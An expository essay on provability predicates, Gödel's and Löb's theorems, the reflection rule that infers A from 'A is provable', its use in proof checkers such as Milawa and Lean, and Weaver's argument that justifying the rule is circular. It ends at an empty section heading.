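# Why a formal system cannot certify its own inference rules: provability predicates, the reflection circle and Löb's theorem

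## Formal systems and the provability predicate

A formal system consists of axioms and rules for deriving further statements from them, all precise enough for a machine to check. A system that contains some arithmetic can express statements about its own proofs, because each proof is a finite string of symbols, which a number can encode. Such a system can therefore state that whatever it proves is true. Kurt Gödel (1931) and Martin Löb (1955) showed that a consistent system cannot prove this about itself in general.

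Suppose a program accepts a statement only when it has a proof of it in a formal system S. Suppose it then derives in S that some statement A has a proof in S, without finding that proof. Its derivation proves "A is provable in S", which is a different statement from A. The program therefore cannot yet accept A, even though accepting A seems natural if A has a proof. It could search for the proof of A, but that might take impractically long. To skip the search, it needs a rule for inferring A from "A is provable in S", and the hard question is whether S itself can justify that rule.

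### Axioms, theorems and soundness

A formal system S has a language, which consists of a set of symbols and a definition of which strings of them count as formulas. A formula with no free variables is a sentence, and is true or false once the symbols have a meaning. Some formulas are axioms. An inference rule lets us derive a new formula mechanically from earlier ones of the right form. For example, modus ponens yields B from A and A → B. A proof is a finite sequence of formulas in which each line is an axiom or follows from earlier lines by a rule, and a theorem is the last line of a proof. "S proves A" means that a proof of A in S exists, whether or not anyone has written it down.

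The standard example is Peano arithmetic, or PA. Its language has 0, a successor mark ′ (so 0′ is 1 and 0′′ is 2), addition and multiplication. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Gödel’s Incompleteness Theorems* presents PA as seven elementary axioms about these symbols plus induction, the principle that if 0 has a property, and n′ has it whenever n does, then every number has it. Induction gives a separate axiom for each formula, so PA has infinitely many axioms, but a machine can still check whether a given formula is one of them. From here on, S is any consistent system, such as PA, that has a mechanically checkable list of axioms and contains enough arithmetic to prove elementary facts about strings encoded as numbers.

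S is consistent if it never proves both a sentence and its negation. An inconsistent system proves every sentence, so S is consistent exactly when it does not prove 0 = 1, which logicians write as ⊥. S is sound if all its theorems are true of the natural numbers. Soundness is a stronger condition than consistency. It also depends on whether the theorems are true of the numbers, whereas consistency depends only on which strings the rules produce.

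Σ1-soundness lies between consistency and soundness. A Σ1 sentence has the form "there is a number n with property P", where a finite computation settles, for each particular n, whether n has P. "There is an odd perfect number" is one. S is Σ1-sound if every Σ1 sentence it proves is true; the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls this 1-consistency. S can prove any true Σ1 sentence by verifying a number that makes it true. But a consistent system can also prove a false Σ1 sentence, which says that a number with P exists even though each number can be checked and found to lack P. Such a system is not Σ1-sound. A Σ1-sound system can still prove false sentences of a more complicated form.

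### Proofs as numbers

The language of arithmetic has terms only for numbers, so Gödel assigned a number to every expression. The scheme in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Gödel Numbering* gives each symbol a number: 1 for 0, 2 for the successor mark, 3 for +, 4 for ×, 5 for =, 8 for →, and so on. It then codes a string of symbols by raising the primes 2, 3, 5, 7 and so on, in order, to the symbols' numbers and multiplying the results. The string "0 = 0" has symbol numbers 1, 5, 1, so its code is 2¹ × 3⁵ × 5¹ = 2430. Every number above 1 factors into primes in exactly one way, so anyone who has 2430 can recover the string.

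Here is a three-line proof that 1 = 1, with the code of each line.

| Line | Why it may stand there | Symbol numbers | Code |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 = 0 | axiom of identity | 1, 5, 1 | 2430 |
| 0 = 0 → 0′ = 0′ | axiom: equal numbers have equal successors | 1, 5, 1, 8, 1, 2, 5, 1, 2 | a number of 24 digits |
| 0′ = 0′ | modus ponens | 1, 2, 5, 1, 2 | 47,643,750 |

The proof is now a sequence of three numbers, which the same method turns into one number, 2 to the power of the first code, times 3 to the power of the second, times 5 to the power of the third. The result has more than 10²³ digits, too many to write out, but the theory needs only that it exists. Other codings give smaller numbers. Visser (2018), in *The Absorption Law, or How to Kreisel a Hilbert-Bernays-Löb*, lists strings by length and then alphabetically and numbers each by its place in the list, so that the code of two joined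 strings is roughly the product of their codes. Smaller codes matter for very weak systems, which cannot prove that enormous numbers exist.

Checking the proof has become arithmetic too. The exponents in the second line's code are 1, 5, 1 (the exponents of "0 = 0"), then 8 (the number of the arrow), then 1, 2, 5, 1, 2 (the exponents of "0′ = 0′"), as modus ponens requires. This requirement is a relation between three numbers, and a formula of arithmetic can express it once exponentiation is defined from addition and multiplication, which takes a little number theory. Other formulas express "x is the code of an axiom of S" and "x is the code of a sequence of formulas". Together, these formulas let us build a formula Prf(x, y), which is true exactly when x codes a proof in S of the formula with code y. For any two numbers, a machine can decide whether Prf holds of them, and S proves the correct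 answer.

The provability predicate Prov(y) is the formula ∃x Prf(x, y), which means that some number codes a proof of the formula with code y. The notation □A abbreviates the Σ1 sentence Prov(⌜A⌝), where ⌜A⌝ is the code of A. A machine can decide Prf but not Prov. If S proves A, a machine that tries 0, 1, 2 and so on will eventually reach the code of a proof. If S does not prove A, the machine will run for ever, and no general method determines in advance which will happen.

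### Four claims that look alike

Let A be Goldbach's conjecture, that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes. There are four claims to distinguish.

- A. This is about even numbers and primes.
- S proves A. This is a claim in English about S: a certain finite sequence of formulas exists.
- □A. This is a sentence of arithmetic, about the existence of one (probably gigantic) number.
- S proves □A. This is again a claim in English about S, and the proof it refers to ends with the line □A, where a proof of Goldbach's conjecture would end with A.

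The program in the opening example has a proof of □A and wants A.

Matthews and Simpson (1996) state in *Reflection using the derivability conditions* that, for any theory of arithmetic S with a mechanically checkable list of axioms, S proves A exactly when □A is true. □A can occur as a line in a proof in S, whereas the English sentence "S proves A" cannot. A and □A can differ in truth value. If A is true but S does not prove it, □A is false. An unsound S also proves some false A, for which □A is true.

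If S proves A, then S also proves □A. The converse holds if S is Σ1-sound, meaning that every Σ1 sentence S proves is true. □A is a Σ1 sentence, so if S proves □A, then □A is true, which means that a proof of A in S exists. Consistency alone does not guarantee the converse.

### The derivability conditions

Most theorems about □ need very little knowledge of how the coding works. They use three properties, the derivability conditions.

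**D1.** If S proves A, then S proves □A. This holds for PA because any proof of A in PA has a code n. PA proves by computation that n codes a proof of A, and therefore proves that some number does.

**D2.** S proves □(A → B) → (□A → □B). Writing a proof of A → B, then a proof of A, then the line B gives a proof of B, and PA proves that the corresponding operation on codes always gives the code of a proof of B.

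**D3.** S proves □A → □□A. The reasoning behind D1 is elementary enough to formalize in PA, using only the assumption that some number codes a proof of A.

Kurahashi (2019), in *A note on derivability conditions*, credits D1 and D2 to David Hilbert and Paul Bernays and D3 to Löb. He also notes that D3 is a special case of provable Σ1-completeness, the fact that the system proves E → □E for every Σ1 sentence E. Since □A is itself a Σ1 sentence, substituting □A for E gives D3. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Provability Logic* lists the three conditions in the order used here, but the encyclopedia's entry on the incompleteness theorems swaps the numbers of D2 and D3.

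D1 is a rule about theorems, under which S proves □A whenever it proves A. It does not imply that S proves the implication A → □A ("if A is true, then A is provable"). For some sentences A, a Σ1-sound S does not prove this implication, as Gödel's example will show.

The conditions also hold for predicates other than provability. Matthews and Simpson repeat an observation by George Boolos and Richard Jeffrey that the predicate "is the code of a formula" meets all three. Under this reading, □A means "A is a formula". If S proves A, then A is a formula, and S can prove that it is, so D1 holds. D2 holds because S proves that B is a formula, and an implication with a provable conclusion is itself provable. D3 holds for the same reason, since "A is a formula" is also a formula. Visser gives an even more trivial example, the predicate x = x, which is true of every number.

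Authors differ on whether such a formula counts as a provability predicate. *Provability predicate*, Sevilla Molina's entry in the Alignment Forum's wiki, defines the term as any formula that meets the conditions, and accepts the always-true formula as a trivial case. Kurahashi also requires that the numbers to which PA proves the predicate applies be exactly the codes of theorems. "Is a formula" fails this test, because PA proves that 0 = 1 is a formula but, if it is consistent, does not prove 0 = 1. Kurahashi's usage suits the present subject better, because □ here always abbreviates the sentence built from Prf. Still, whatever follows from D1 to D3 alone is also true of "is a formula", so an argument that needs □ to mean provability has to draw on how Prf is built.

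### The diagonal lemma and Gödel's theorems

The other tool is the diagonal lemma, which lets us build sentences that in effect refer to themselves. For every formula C(x) with one free variable, there is a sentence D such that S proves D ↔ C(⌜D⌝).

The construction in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Diagonalization Lemma* relies on substitution. Let sub(m, n) be the code of the formula obtained by putting the numeral for n in place of the free variable in the formula with code m. This is a mechanical operation on numbers, so arithmetic can express it. Now let B(x) be the formula "C holds of sub(x, x)", and let k be its code. Let D be the sentence B(k), which states that C holds of sub(k, k). By definition, sub(k, k) is the code of the sentence obtained by putting the numeral for k into B(x), which is D. S can carry out this calculation, so it proves that D holds if and only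 if C holds of ⌜D⌝.

The lemma shows only that D is equivalent to the statement that D has property C. D is a long statement about numbers, and the common description of D as "saying of itself" that it has property C suggests that the two statements have the same meaning, which the proof does not show.

Applying the lemma with "not provable in S" as C gives Gödel's sentence G, for which S proves G ↔ ¬□G. Suppose S proved G. Then it would prove □G by D1 and ¬□G by the equivalence, so it would be inconsistent. A consistent S therefore does not prove G. Suppose instead that S proved ¬G. Then it would prove □G by the equivalence. If S is Σ1-sound, □G would be true, so S would also prove G, which was just ruled out. So a Σ1-sound S proves neither G nor its negation. This is Gödel's first incompleteness theorem. In 1936 J. Barkley Rosser found a different sentence for which consistency alone is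 enough. G is true, because it is equivalent to its own unprovability and S does not prove it.

The sentence G shows why D1 cannot be replaced by the implication A → □A. If S proved G → □G, it would also prove ¬G, because S proves G ↔ ¬□G. No Σ1-sound system proves ¬G.

The sentence ¬□⊥ states that no number codes a proof of 0 = 1 in S. Logicians call it Con(S), for "S is consistent". Gödel's second incompleteness theorem states that if S is consistent, S does not prove Con(S). The theorem does not rule out that a different system proves the consistency of S, or that people have excellent reasons to believe in it.

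The theorem already answers the program's question in one case. Since S refutes ⊥, the sentence ¬□⊥ is equivalent in S to □⊥ → ⊥, which is "if A is provable, then A" with ⊥ for A. So S cannot prove this implication when A is ⊥. Löb's theorem extends this to every sentence A that S does not prove.

D1 to D3 matter because the second theorem, unlike the first, depends on how one writes the predicate. An example is the predicate "S proves x, and x is not the code of ⊥"; Visser includes one of this form among his examples. If S is consistent, this predicate applies to exactly the theorems of S, as Prov does. Yet S trivially proves that it does not apply to ⊥, and so S "proves its own consistency" in a worthless sense. The predicate fails D2, because to prove D2 for it, S would have to rule out that A → ⊥ and A are both provable, which would mean proving its own consistency.

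Even when a provability predicate satisfies D1 to D3, whether the system can prove its own consistency can depend on how consistency is expressed. Kurahashi compares ¬□⊥ with the weaker statement "some formula is not provable", which he identifies as the form in which Gödel stated the theorem. The two are equivalent for the standard □. But Kurahashi constructs predicates that satisfy D1 to D3 and for which the system proves the weaker statement, so the three conditions are not enough to establish the theorem as Gödel originally worded it.

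The second theorem also lets us build a consistent system that is not Σ1-sound. Visser starts from elementary arithmetic (EA), a fragment of PA with a single axiom, and adds the arithmetical sentence "EA proves 0 = 1" as a second axiom. This axiom is false, but the enlarged system T is consistent, because a contradiction in T would yield a proof in EA that EA is consistent, which the second theorem rules out. T proves that every proof in EA is also a proof in T, so T proves □⊥, where □ now means provability in T. But □⊥ is false, since T does not prove ⊥. For each particular number, T also proves that the number does not code a proof of 0 = 1. T still proves that some number does code such a proof, and no finite collection of the separate results contradicts this. A program that reasoned in T and inferred A whenever it had proved □A would conclude that 0 = 1.

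## The rule that passes from "A is provable" to A

In the unsound system T above, a program that inferred A from □A derived 0 = 1. In PA the same inference is harmless if PA is Σ1-sound. But "if A is provable, then A" can mean three different things, and even in PA only some of them are harmless.

- Closure is a fact about S: whenever S proves □A, S also proves A. It leaves S exactly as it is.
- The elimination rule is an addition to S. Anyone who has proved □A may write A as the next line. The symbol □ keeps its old meaning, which is that a proof exists in S without the rule.
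- The soundness implication is the sentence □A → A. Adopting it as an axiom for every A gives S infinitely many new axioms, which together make up the local reflection principle.

If the implications □A → A are added as axioms, modus ponens leads from □A to A, so they yield everything that the rule yields. They also yield Con(S), which is equivalent to the implication for A = ⊥ and which a consistent S does not prove. Adding the implications therefore always strengthens a consistent S, whereas adding the rule strengthens S only if S is not already closed under it.

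### When the rule adds no theorems

A rule is admissible if adding it to a system yields no new theorems. The elimination rule is admissible for every Σ1-sound S, and the proof of this gives a method for removing the rule from any proof that uses it.

In a proof that uses the rule, let A be the first sentence obtained by it. The sentence □A appears on an earlier line, and nothing before A depends on the rule, so S alone proves □A. Since S is Σ1-sound, □A is true, so a proof of A in S exists and a search will find it. Inserting that proof where the rule supplied A removes one use of the rule. Repeating this removes every use and leaves an ordinary proof in S with the same last line, though it may be enormously longer than the original.

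Harrison's *Metatheory and Reflection in Theorem Proving* (1995), a survey of theorem provers that reason about their own proofs, gives a version of the rule for two systems. If a system M proves "A is provable in S", the rule lets us infer A in S. This adds no theorems to S as long as M is Σ1-sound. The requirement applies to M because the claim that a proof exists comes from M.

For a consistent S, the rule is admissible only if S is Σ1-sound. Suppose that S proves a false Σ1 sentence, "some number has property P". The diagonal lemma gives a sentence A that S proves equivalent to "some number n has P, and no number below n codes a proof of A". S proves □A by cases on the smallest n with P. If a number below n codes a proof of A, then □A holds. If none does, then A holds, and since A is equivalent to a Σ1 sentence, provable Σ1-completeness gives □A. But S does not prove A. If it did, some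 number p would code the proof, and S would prove that no number up to p has P. Any number with P would then be larger than p, which contradicts A, so S would be inconsistent. The rule would therefore add A to the theorems of S, and A is false because no number has P.

The proof of admissibility assumes that S is Σ1-sound, which S cannot prove. Σ1-soundness implies consistency, so a proof of it in S would also give a proof of Con(S). Anyone who adds the rule therefore relies on an argument about S made outside S.

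### A consistent system that the rule makes inconsistent

For a counterpart based on PA, let T now be PA with the axiom ¬Con(PA), which states that PA proves 0 = 1. As before, T is consistent if PA is. But T proves □⊥, where □ means provability in T, so the elimination rule gives ⊥. The method for removing the rule fails here because it would search for ever for a proof of 0 = 1 in T, and no such proof exists.

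Harrison notes that the construction works for any consistent S in place of PA. Every consistent system therefore has a consistent extension that the rule makes inconsistent, so consistency is not enough to make the rule safe. The two-system version can even make a sound system inconsistent. If we added A to PA whenever T proved "PA proves A", T's new axiom alone would make us add 0 = 1.

### Why the rule applies only to theorems

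We must not apply the elimination rule under a temporary assumption. If we could, we could assume □A, infer A, and discharge the assumption to get □A → A. We could do this for every A, so the rule would be equivalent to the local reflection principle. Harrison (1996), in *Metatheory and reflection*, calls the absence of hypotheses crucial for this reason.

The proof of admissibility replaced each use of the rule with an actual proof of A, which had to exist because □A was a theorem and therefore true. This fails when □A is only an assumption, because an assumption need not be true. For example, if we assume □⊥ in a consistent system, there is no proof of ⊥ to insert.

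D1 also applies only to theorems, not to assumptions, since a Σ1-sound S does not prove G → □G for Gödel's sentence G. The rule of logic that passes from a theorem P(x) to "every x has P" is a more familiar example. If it could be applied under the assumption that x is even, it would show that if one number is even, all numbers are.

If S is sound, using the elimination rule under assumptions keeps it sound, because every implication □A → A is true. But the resulting system proves Con(S), which S does not, so the rule does more than shorten proofs of the theorems of S. □A means that some number codes a proof of A, and the extra strength comes from not specifying the number. For any particular number n, S already proves "if n codes a proof of A, then A". *On a Hierarchy of Reflection Principles in Peano Arithmetic* (2014) extends this principle to more complicated statements about named proofs.

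### How much the rule can shorten a proof

In specially constructed cases, the rule can shorten a proof by any amount. Harrison adapts Gödel's construction to produce sentences whose proofs all exceed a chosen length. Let L be a sentence that S proves equivalent to "every proof of L in S has more than 10¹⁰⁰ symbols". If L were false, a proof of L with at most that many symbols would exist. S could verify that proof and so refute L, which would make S inconsistent. So L is true, and S can prove it by checking that no string of up to 10¹⁰⁰ symbols is a proof of L. Because L is true, every proof of L in S is too long to write down.

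S nevertheless has a manageable proof of □L. If L is false, then L has a proof with at most 10¹⁰⁰ symbols, so □L holds. If L is true, a written record of checking every string of at most 10¹⁰⁰ symbols would be a proof of L, so □L holds again. S can establish the second case by provable Σ1-completeness, without carrying out the search. The length of this argument hardly depends on the number 10¹⁰⁰, and one application of the elimination rule then gives L.

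Harrison doubted that ordinary mathematics contains many theorems like L, and in 1995 he knew of no natural example. Designers of proof checkers wanted to shorten more routine proofs. For example, deriving an algebraic identity from the commutative, associative and distributive laws can be long and tedious, although a simple algorithm can check that the identity holds.

### A proof checker that accepts new rules

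In *Metamathematical Extensibility for Theorem Verifiers and Proof-Checkers* (1977, journal version 1979), Davis and Schwartz designed a checker that could turn such algorithms into rules. Their system, VT, keeps a library of verified sentences and a list of inference rules, each a mechanical test of whether a conclusion follows from given premises. To add a test, the user must supply a proof, in a form VT already accepts, that whenever the test approves a conclusion and the premises are provable, the conclusion is provable too. The statement proved is called the "justifying sentence".

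The justifying sentence ends with "the conclusion is provable", not with the conclusion itself. Suppose the new test approves B and all the premises have proofs. By D1, the original system proves that the premises are provable, and so it proves □B. Adding B to the library still requires the step from □B to B. Davis and Schwartz prove that this step is safe, and that no sequence of added rules lets VT accept a sentence it could not have verified at the start. Their proof assumes that the original system is Σ1-sound, which they call weak ω-consistency. They also point out that the original system cannot prove all of this about itself, because the assumption implies its consistency.

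To measure the benefit of new rules, they defined the difficulty of a sentence as the length of the shortest input that makes the checker accept it. A sentence that the checker could never accept has infinite difficulty, and no new rule changes that. They conjectured that new rules would greatly reduce the difficulty of large classes of sentences that already had proofs, but they could not prove this.

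Each new rule also changes what counts as a proof, so VT rebuilds its formula for provability after every addition. The elimination rule raises the same issue because □ covers only proofs that don't use the rule. Reasoning about proofs that do use it requires a new predicate □₁, and reasoning about proofs that apply the rule to □₁ requires □₂. Harrison uses Löb's theorem to show that no single predicate can satisfy D1 to D3 and also end this series. Researchers working on Nuprl, a prover for constructive mathematics, tried two arrangements. One was an infinite sequence of logics, in which each level describes what is provable in the level below. The other was a single logic that attaches a number to each use of the rule and allows only lower numbers in the proofs it refers to. Harrison knew of no practical application of either.

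### Objections to the rule in practice

Harrison doubted that the rule would save much computing time. Davis and Schwartz count the use of an algebra rule as a single step. But to prove an identity a₁ + … + aₙ = b₁ + … + bₙ whose two sides contain the same terms in different orders, the rule has to compare the two collections of terms, which takes on the order of n² operations in the worst case, or n log n if the terms can be sorted. HOL, the prover Harrison worked with, builds every theorem from eight primitive rules. He argues that a program can produce a full proof of the identity from such rules in the same order of time, so the special rule would save only a constant factor.

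The prover can save more time by running the new procedure as compiled code. But the proof of correctness is usually about a mathematical function, and the program written to compute that function may not match it. Robert Boyer and J Moore faced this problem in 1981 when they let users of their NQTHM prover add verified simplification procedures. Integers in the logic have no upper limit, but in the version of Lisp that ran the prover, a sum that was too large silently wrapped round to a wrong value. Boyer and Moore wrote an addition function that failed on overflow, but their argument that the code matched the logic remained informal.

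According to Harrison, NQTHM was the only major practical prover to have used reflection, and even its users rarely added procedures. He preferred the design of HOL, which goes back to the prover Edinburgh LCF. In this design, the programming language has a special data type for theorems, and only the primitive rules can create objects of that type. Users can write any procedure using these rules. A faulty procedure may fail to produce a theorem, but it cannot produce a false one, so nobody has to verify it. I find Harrison's case persuasive for simple algebra, though sentences like L show that it cannot hold for every theorem.

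### How later provers handle the rule

Milawa is a working prover close to the design of Martin Davis and Schwartz. Jared Davis and Myreen (2015), in *The reflective Milawa theorem prover is sound*, describe how it starts with a kernel of 1,700 lines of Lisp and replaces its own proof checker with a series of more powerful ones. Each checker verifies the next one before the next one replaces it. According to the project's page, *Milawa*, this verification shows that the new checker accepts only formulas that the first one accepts. So when a later checker accepts A, the user has grounds for believing that a proof of A exists in the original format, without having that proof. Accepting A on those grounds amounts to using the elimination rule.

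Davis and Myreen used a different prover, HOL4, to verify that this is safe. They proved that Milawa's logic is sound, that the kernel implements the logic correctly, and that their Lisp system runs the kernel correctly. Together these results show that Milawa accepts only true statements, however its users extend it. The proof covers 8,200 lines of machine code but not a 200-line C program that allocates memory at the start.

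HOL4 and related provers follow the LCF design, so they need no rule that passes from "A is provable" to A, but users still have to trust the kernel. *HOL in HOL* (Benzmüller and Kirchner, 2026) describes how Harrison proved the full kernel of HOL Light sound after adding an axiom that a large universe of sets exists. The soundness theorem of Candle, a later project, explicitly assumes that such a universe exists.

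Another way to avoid the rule is to prove A directly from the result of a computation, without first proving □A. The user writes a test for a limited class of statements and proves once that if the test returns "true" on an input, the corresponding statement holds. The prover then runs the test and obtains the statement by modus ponens. The system can prove this implication, even though it cannot prove □A → A in general, because the implication concerns one particular test and a class of statements whose truth the system can define. Boyer and Moore's simplifiers already worked this way, and *MirrorShard* (2013) describes "proof by reflection" as an established technique in provers based on type theory.

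A recent example concerns the Erdős–Mollin–Walsh conjecture, that no three consecutive numbers are all powerful (a number is powerful if the square of each of its prime factors also divides it). *A Kernel-Certified Verification of the Erdős-Mollin-Walsh Conjecture below 10¹⁴* (2026) combines one general soundness theorem with thousands of small tests that the prover's kernel evaluates. A single large kernel computation failed before reaching 10⁹. The version split into small tests reached 10¹⁴ in about 30 hours of processor time, with at most 7.9 GB of kernel memory per process.

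The kernel of a prover evaluates such tests slowly, and Lean, a widely used proof assistant, offers a faster option. According to Lean's documentation, the command `native_decide` compiles a test, runs it as an ordinary program, checks that the answer is "true", and adds an axiom asserting that answer. Like the elimination rule, this accepts a statement without a full proof, but with weaker support. The rule starts from a proof in S that a proof of A exists, whereas here the user trusts the compiler. Carneiro (2025), in *ofReduceBool and all that*, objected that the user is in fact trusting an unlimited set of compiler extensions, since Lean lets programmers substitute one piece of code for another.

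Until early 2026, every theorem that relied on this method listed the same general axioms, so readers could not tell from the list which computations the theorem used. In February 2026 the developers announced on Lean Zulip (2026), their discussion forum, that each computation would appear as a separate named axiom, linked to the place in the proof that introduced it. A reader can now see which results a theorem takes from compiled code and check them by other means.

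## How the justification of the rule uses the rule

The proof that the elimination rule is admissible assumes that S is Σ1-sound, which S cannot prove. But most people who find the rule obvious reason instead that a proof of A is a conclusive reason to accept A, so if a proof exists, A must hold. This reasoning is not about any particular formal system, so Gödel's second theorem does not obviously limit it. Nik Weaver, a mathematician at Washington University in St. Louis, has examined it in several papers and argues that it relies on the principle it is meant to support.

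### Assertibility

Weaver (2025), in *A Formal System for Reasoning about Assertibility, Truth, and Meaningfulness*, calls a sentence assertible if we can be rationally compelled to affirm it. For Weaver, a proof is an argument that compels a rational person to accept its conclusion, whatever axioms it uses. We write △A for "A is assertible", while □A still means that A has a proof in the formal system S.

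Weaver (2011) argues in *The Semantic Conception of Proof* that assertibility cannot be the same thing as provability in a single formal system. For any system of arithmetic with a mechanically checkable list of axioms, the formal proofs fail to match the arguments we find compelling. If we can see that the system's theorems are true, we can also see that the system is consistent, which it does not prove. If we cannot see that its theorems are true, its proofs do not compel us to accept anything.

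Weaver accepts the principle A → △A, which he calls capture. His reason is that a proof must be recognizable as a proof, so anyone who has a proof of A can also prove that A is assertible. Capture is stronger than D1, which covers only theorems. He calls the converse, △A → A, release. As with □, there is also a release rule, which lets us write A once we have proved △A.

The release implication looks safer than □A → A. If S is unsound, □A can be true while A is false. But an argument for a falsehood is surely not a compelling proof, so a compelling proof of A seems to guarantee A. According to Weaver, many authors have taken this to be self-evident.

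### The circle in the constructive argument

Weaver does not assume that every statement about assertibility is either true or false. Whether "this rule is sound" is true depends on whether the rule leads only from truths to truths, which could in turn depend on whether that same statement is true. He therefore explains the logical words as constructive mathematicians do, by saying what counts as a proof of each kind of statement. On the usual constructive account, a proof of "if A then B" is a method for turning any proof of A into a proof of B.

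Weaver (2015), in *A consistent formal system which verifies its own consistency*, applies this account to the release implication.

1. "A is assertible" means that some p proves A.
2. A proof of this statement therefore gives us p, together with an argument q that p proves A.
3. A proof of △A → A must turn any such p and q into a proof of A.
4. The obvious candidate is p.
5. We can offer p only if p really does prove A. But q gives us something different, a proof of the statement "p proves A".

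To use q, we have to pass from "it is provable that p proves A" to "p proves A". This is the release implication again, with "p proves A" in place of A. We could try to justify this new instance in the same way, by offering q as the proof of "p proves A". This leads to the reflection circle, because we would then need to know that q really is a proof of that sentence, and so we would need release for a still longer sentence.

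Proofs are recognizable, meaning that if p proves A, we can see that it does. This does not help here, because we have an argument that p proves A and want to know whether that argument is right. If we have p in front of us, we can read it and be convinced, but then we accept A because of p, without using the release implication. We need the implication only when we have only a description of p, or when p is too long to read.

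For □, the difficulty arises only when the proof is not specified, because S can check by computation whether any particular number codes a proof. For assertibility, the difficulty remains even when we can name p, because no computation can determine whether an argument is rationally compelling.

Weaver also found the circle in the usual constructive account of "if" and "every". He imagines a program that takes positive whole numbers a, b, c and n, with n at least 3, computes aⁿ + bⁿ and cⁿ, and compares the results digit by digit. Fermat's last theorem guarantees that the two results differ, so the program produces a correct verification of this for every input. If a proof of "every x has property P" were just a method that yields a proof for each x, this trivial program would be a proof of Fermat's last theorem.

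Even if we also require that we can see that the program always succeeds, we would see only that each case has a proof, and we would still need release to accept the cases themselves. Weaver therefore requires a proof of "every x has P" to be a single argument that compels us to accept P for every x. Likewise, a proof of "if A then B" must compel us to accept B once we grant A. On this stricter account, the argument for release still stops at step 5.

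This shows only that one justification fails, and Weaver claims only that there is no obvious way around the circle. He has a further reason for suspicion about the release implication. Suppose we accept a formal system S and then add an axiom saying that S is consistent. The axiom endorses reasoning that we could already carry out in S. Now suppose we add an axiom saying that the new system, including this very axiom, is consistent. By Gödel's second theorem, the result is inconsistent. The release implication resembles the second axiom because it applies to every compelling proof, including, once we accept it, the proofs that use it.

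### A contradiction from the release implication

The assertible liar shows that the circle is harmful. Let U be the sentence "U is not assertible", so U ↔ ¬△U by definition. If the release implication holds for U, a contradiction follows in a few lines.

| Line | Statement | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | U ↔ ¬△U | definition of U |
| 2 | △U → U | release implication for U |
| 3 | △U → ¬△U | lines 1 and 2 |
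| 4 | ¬△U | by line 3, △U would imply its own negation |
| 5 | U | lines 1 and 4 |
| 6 | △U | lines 1 to 5 are a proof of U |
| 7 | ⊥ | lines 4 and 6 |

The derivation does not use the implication U → △U or the law of excluded middle, that every sentence is either true or false. Line 6 relies only on the fact that a sentence we have just proved is assertible, which is hard to dispute, so the problem is probably in line 2.

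The derivation also works for □, which weakens the objection that the sentence U is to blame because a sentence about its own assertibility has no clear meaning. If we replace △ by □ and U by Gödel's sentence G, line 1 is a theorem of S and line 6 follows by D1. So if S proved □G → G, it would be inconsistent. G cannot be dismissed as meaningless, because it is an ordinary statement about numbers, built by the diagonal lemma.

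In slides from 2015, Weaver makes the argument with a different sentence, "the negation of this sentence is assertible", and concludes that if we assume no falsehood is provable, we can prove a falsehood, which we avoid by leaving open the possibility that falsehoods are provable.

### What remains if we keep only the rule

The derivation stops at line 2 if we have only the release rule. The release rule, like the elimination rule, applies only to theorems, so we cannot recover that line by assuming △U and inferring U.

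If we assume U, then U is not assertible by definition but is assertible by capture. This is a contradiction, so we have proved ¬U. Since U is equivalent to ¬△U, we have also proved ¬¬△U, "it is not the case that U is not assertible". If U were assertible, then both U and ¬U would be, and hence so would 0 = 1. In symbols, △U → △⊥.

In classical logic, ¬¬△U would give △U, and the release rule would then give U, which contradicts ¬U. Restricting release to a rule is therefore not enough to keep a system with capture consistent. Weaver also works in intuitionistic logic, the logic of constructive mathematics, which drops excluded middle and with it the step from ¬¬△U to △U. With both restrictions, he can prove several such systems consistent, including the one in the 2025 paper.

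The drawback is that Weaver's systems prove an odd theorem, ¬¬△⊥, which means that the statement "0 = 1 is not assertible" leads to a contradiction. Suppose that 0 = 1 is not assertible. Since △U → △⊥, U is not assertible either, which contradicts ¬¬△U. Weaver takes the theorem constructively to mean that we cannot rule out that 0 = 1 is assertible. He concedes that the related facts about U are "not a happy conclusion", though they involve no contradiction.

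This is a serious drawback. If "assertible" means that we can be rationally compelled to affirm something, we want to say that nobody can be rationally compelled to affirm 0 = 1. Weaver's logic refutes that statement. Weaver himself seems to rely on the statement in his slides when he passes from "every theorem of PA is assertible" to "0 = 1 is not a theorem of PA", though a longer formal derivation in the same slides avoids the step. A critic could avoid the odd theorem by rejecting capture as an implication, since the proof of ¬¬△U depends on it. This would not save the release implication, because the table above does not use capture in that form.

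### Accepting the rule one use at a time

Restricting release to a rule removes the contradiction but does not justify the rule. Weaver supports the rule in the 2025 paper by observing that a constructive proof of △A is supposed to provide a proof of A. We ought to be able to recognize this proof and infer A, so the rule should be correct in at least some settings.

But he adds that the rule, "taken as a global principle", is open to the same criticism as the implication. To adopt it everywhere, we must assume that every compelling proof of △A provides a proof of A. Once we adopt it, the compelling proofs include those that use it, so we again rely on the rule to support itself. His 2011 paper affirmed the rule without this warning. In the 2025 paper he uses it only for convenience and explains how to replace it with rule versions of some of his axioms.

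Weaver (2013), in *Paradoxes of Rational Agency and Formal Systems That Verify Their Own Soundness*, suggests how we might come to accept the rule gradually. We begin with a system that lacks the rule and whose proofs we find compelling. If it proves △A, we accept that A is assertible, so we accept A. This makes us willing to accept proofs that use the rule once. If one of those proofs ends with △B, we accept B, and so we come to accept proofs that use the rule twice, and so on.

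This avoids the circle for any particular proof, because our endorsement of the proof never depends on itself. A proof that uses the rule forty times takes forty rounds of acceptance, and in each round we endorse only reasoning that contains fewer uses of the rule.

The stages are safe only if the starting system is right about what is provable, and the defence still assumes this. If we started from PA with the false axiom ¬Con(PA), and read △ as provability in that system, a single use of the rule would again give 0 = 1.

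Each round also contains its own release step, in which we accept that A is assertible, "so we accept A". The stages determine which proofs we may apply this step to, but they give us no new reason to take it. Anyone who doubted that "A is assertible" supports A would reject the step the first time it was used.

The stages also don't justify a general statement about all of them. For each number k, we can come to accept the proofs that use the rule k times, but to adopt the rule we have to accept in advance proofs that use it any number of times. Going from "we could come to accept each stage" to "every stage is correct" is the same kind of step that would have turned the little program into a proof of Fermat's last theorem.

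The limit has a formal counterpart. Weaver's 2013 system has no release rule, and it proves that each of its theorems is assertible. Weaver left the rule out partly because it would complicate this result. If the rule were added and a proof of A used it k times, the system could conclude only A preceded by k + 1 copies of △, which is △△A for one use. Removing the extra copies would require applying the release rule again.

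### Other rules that support themselves

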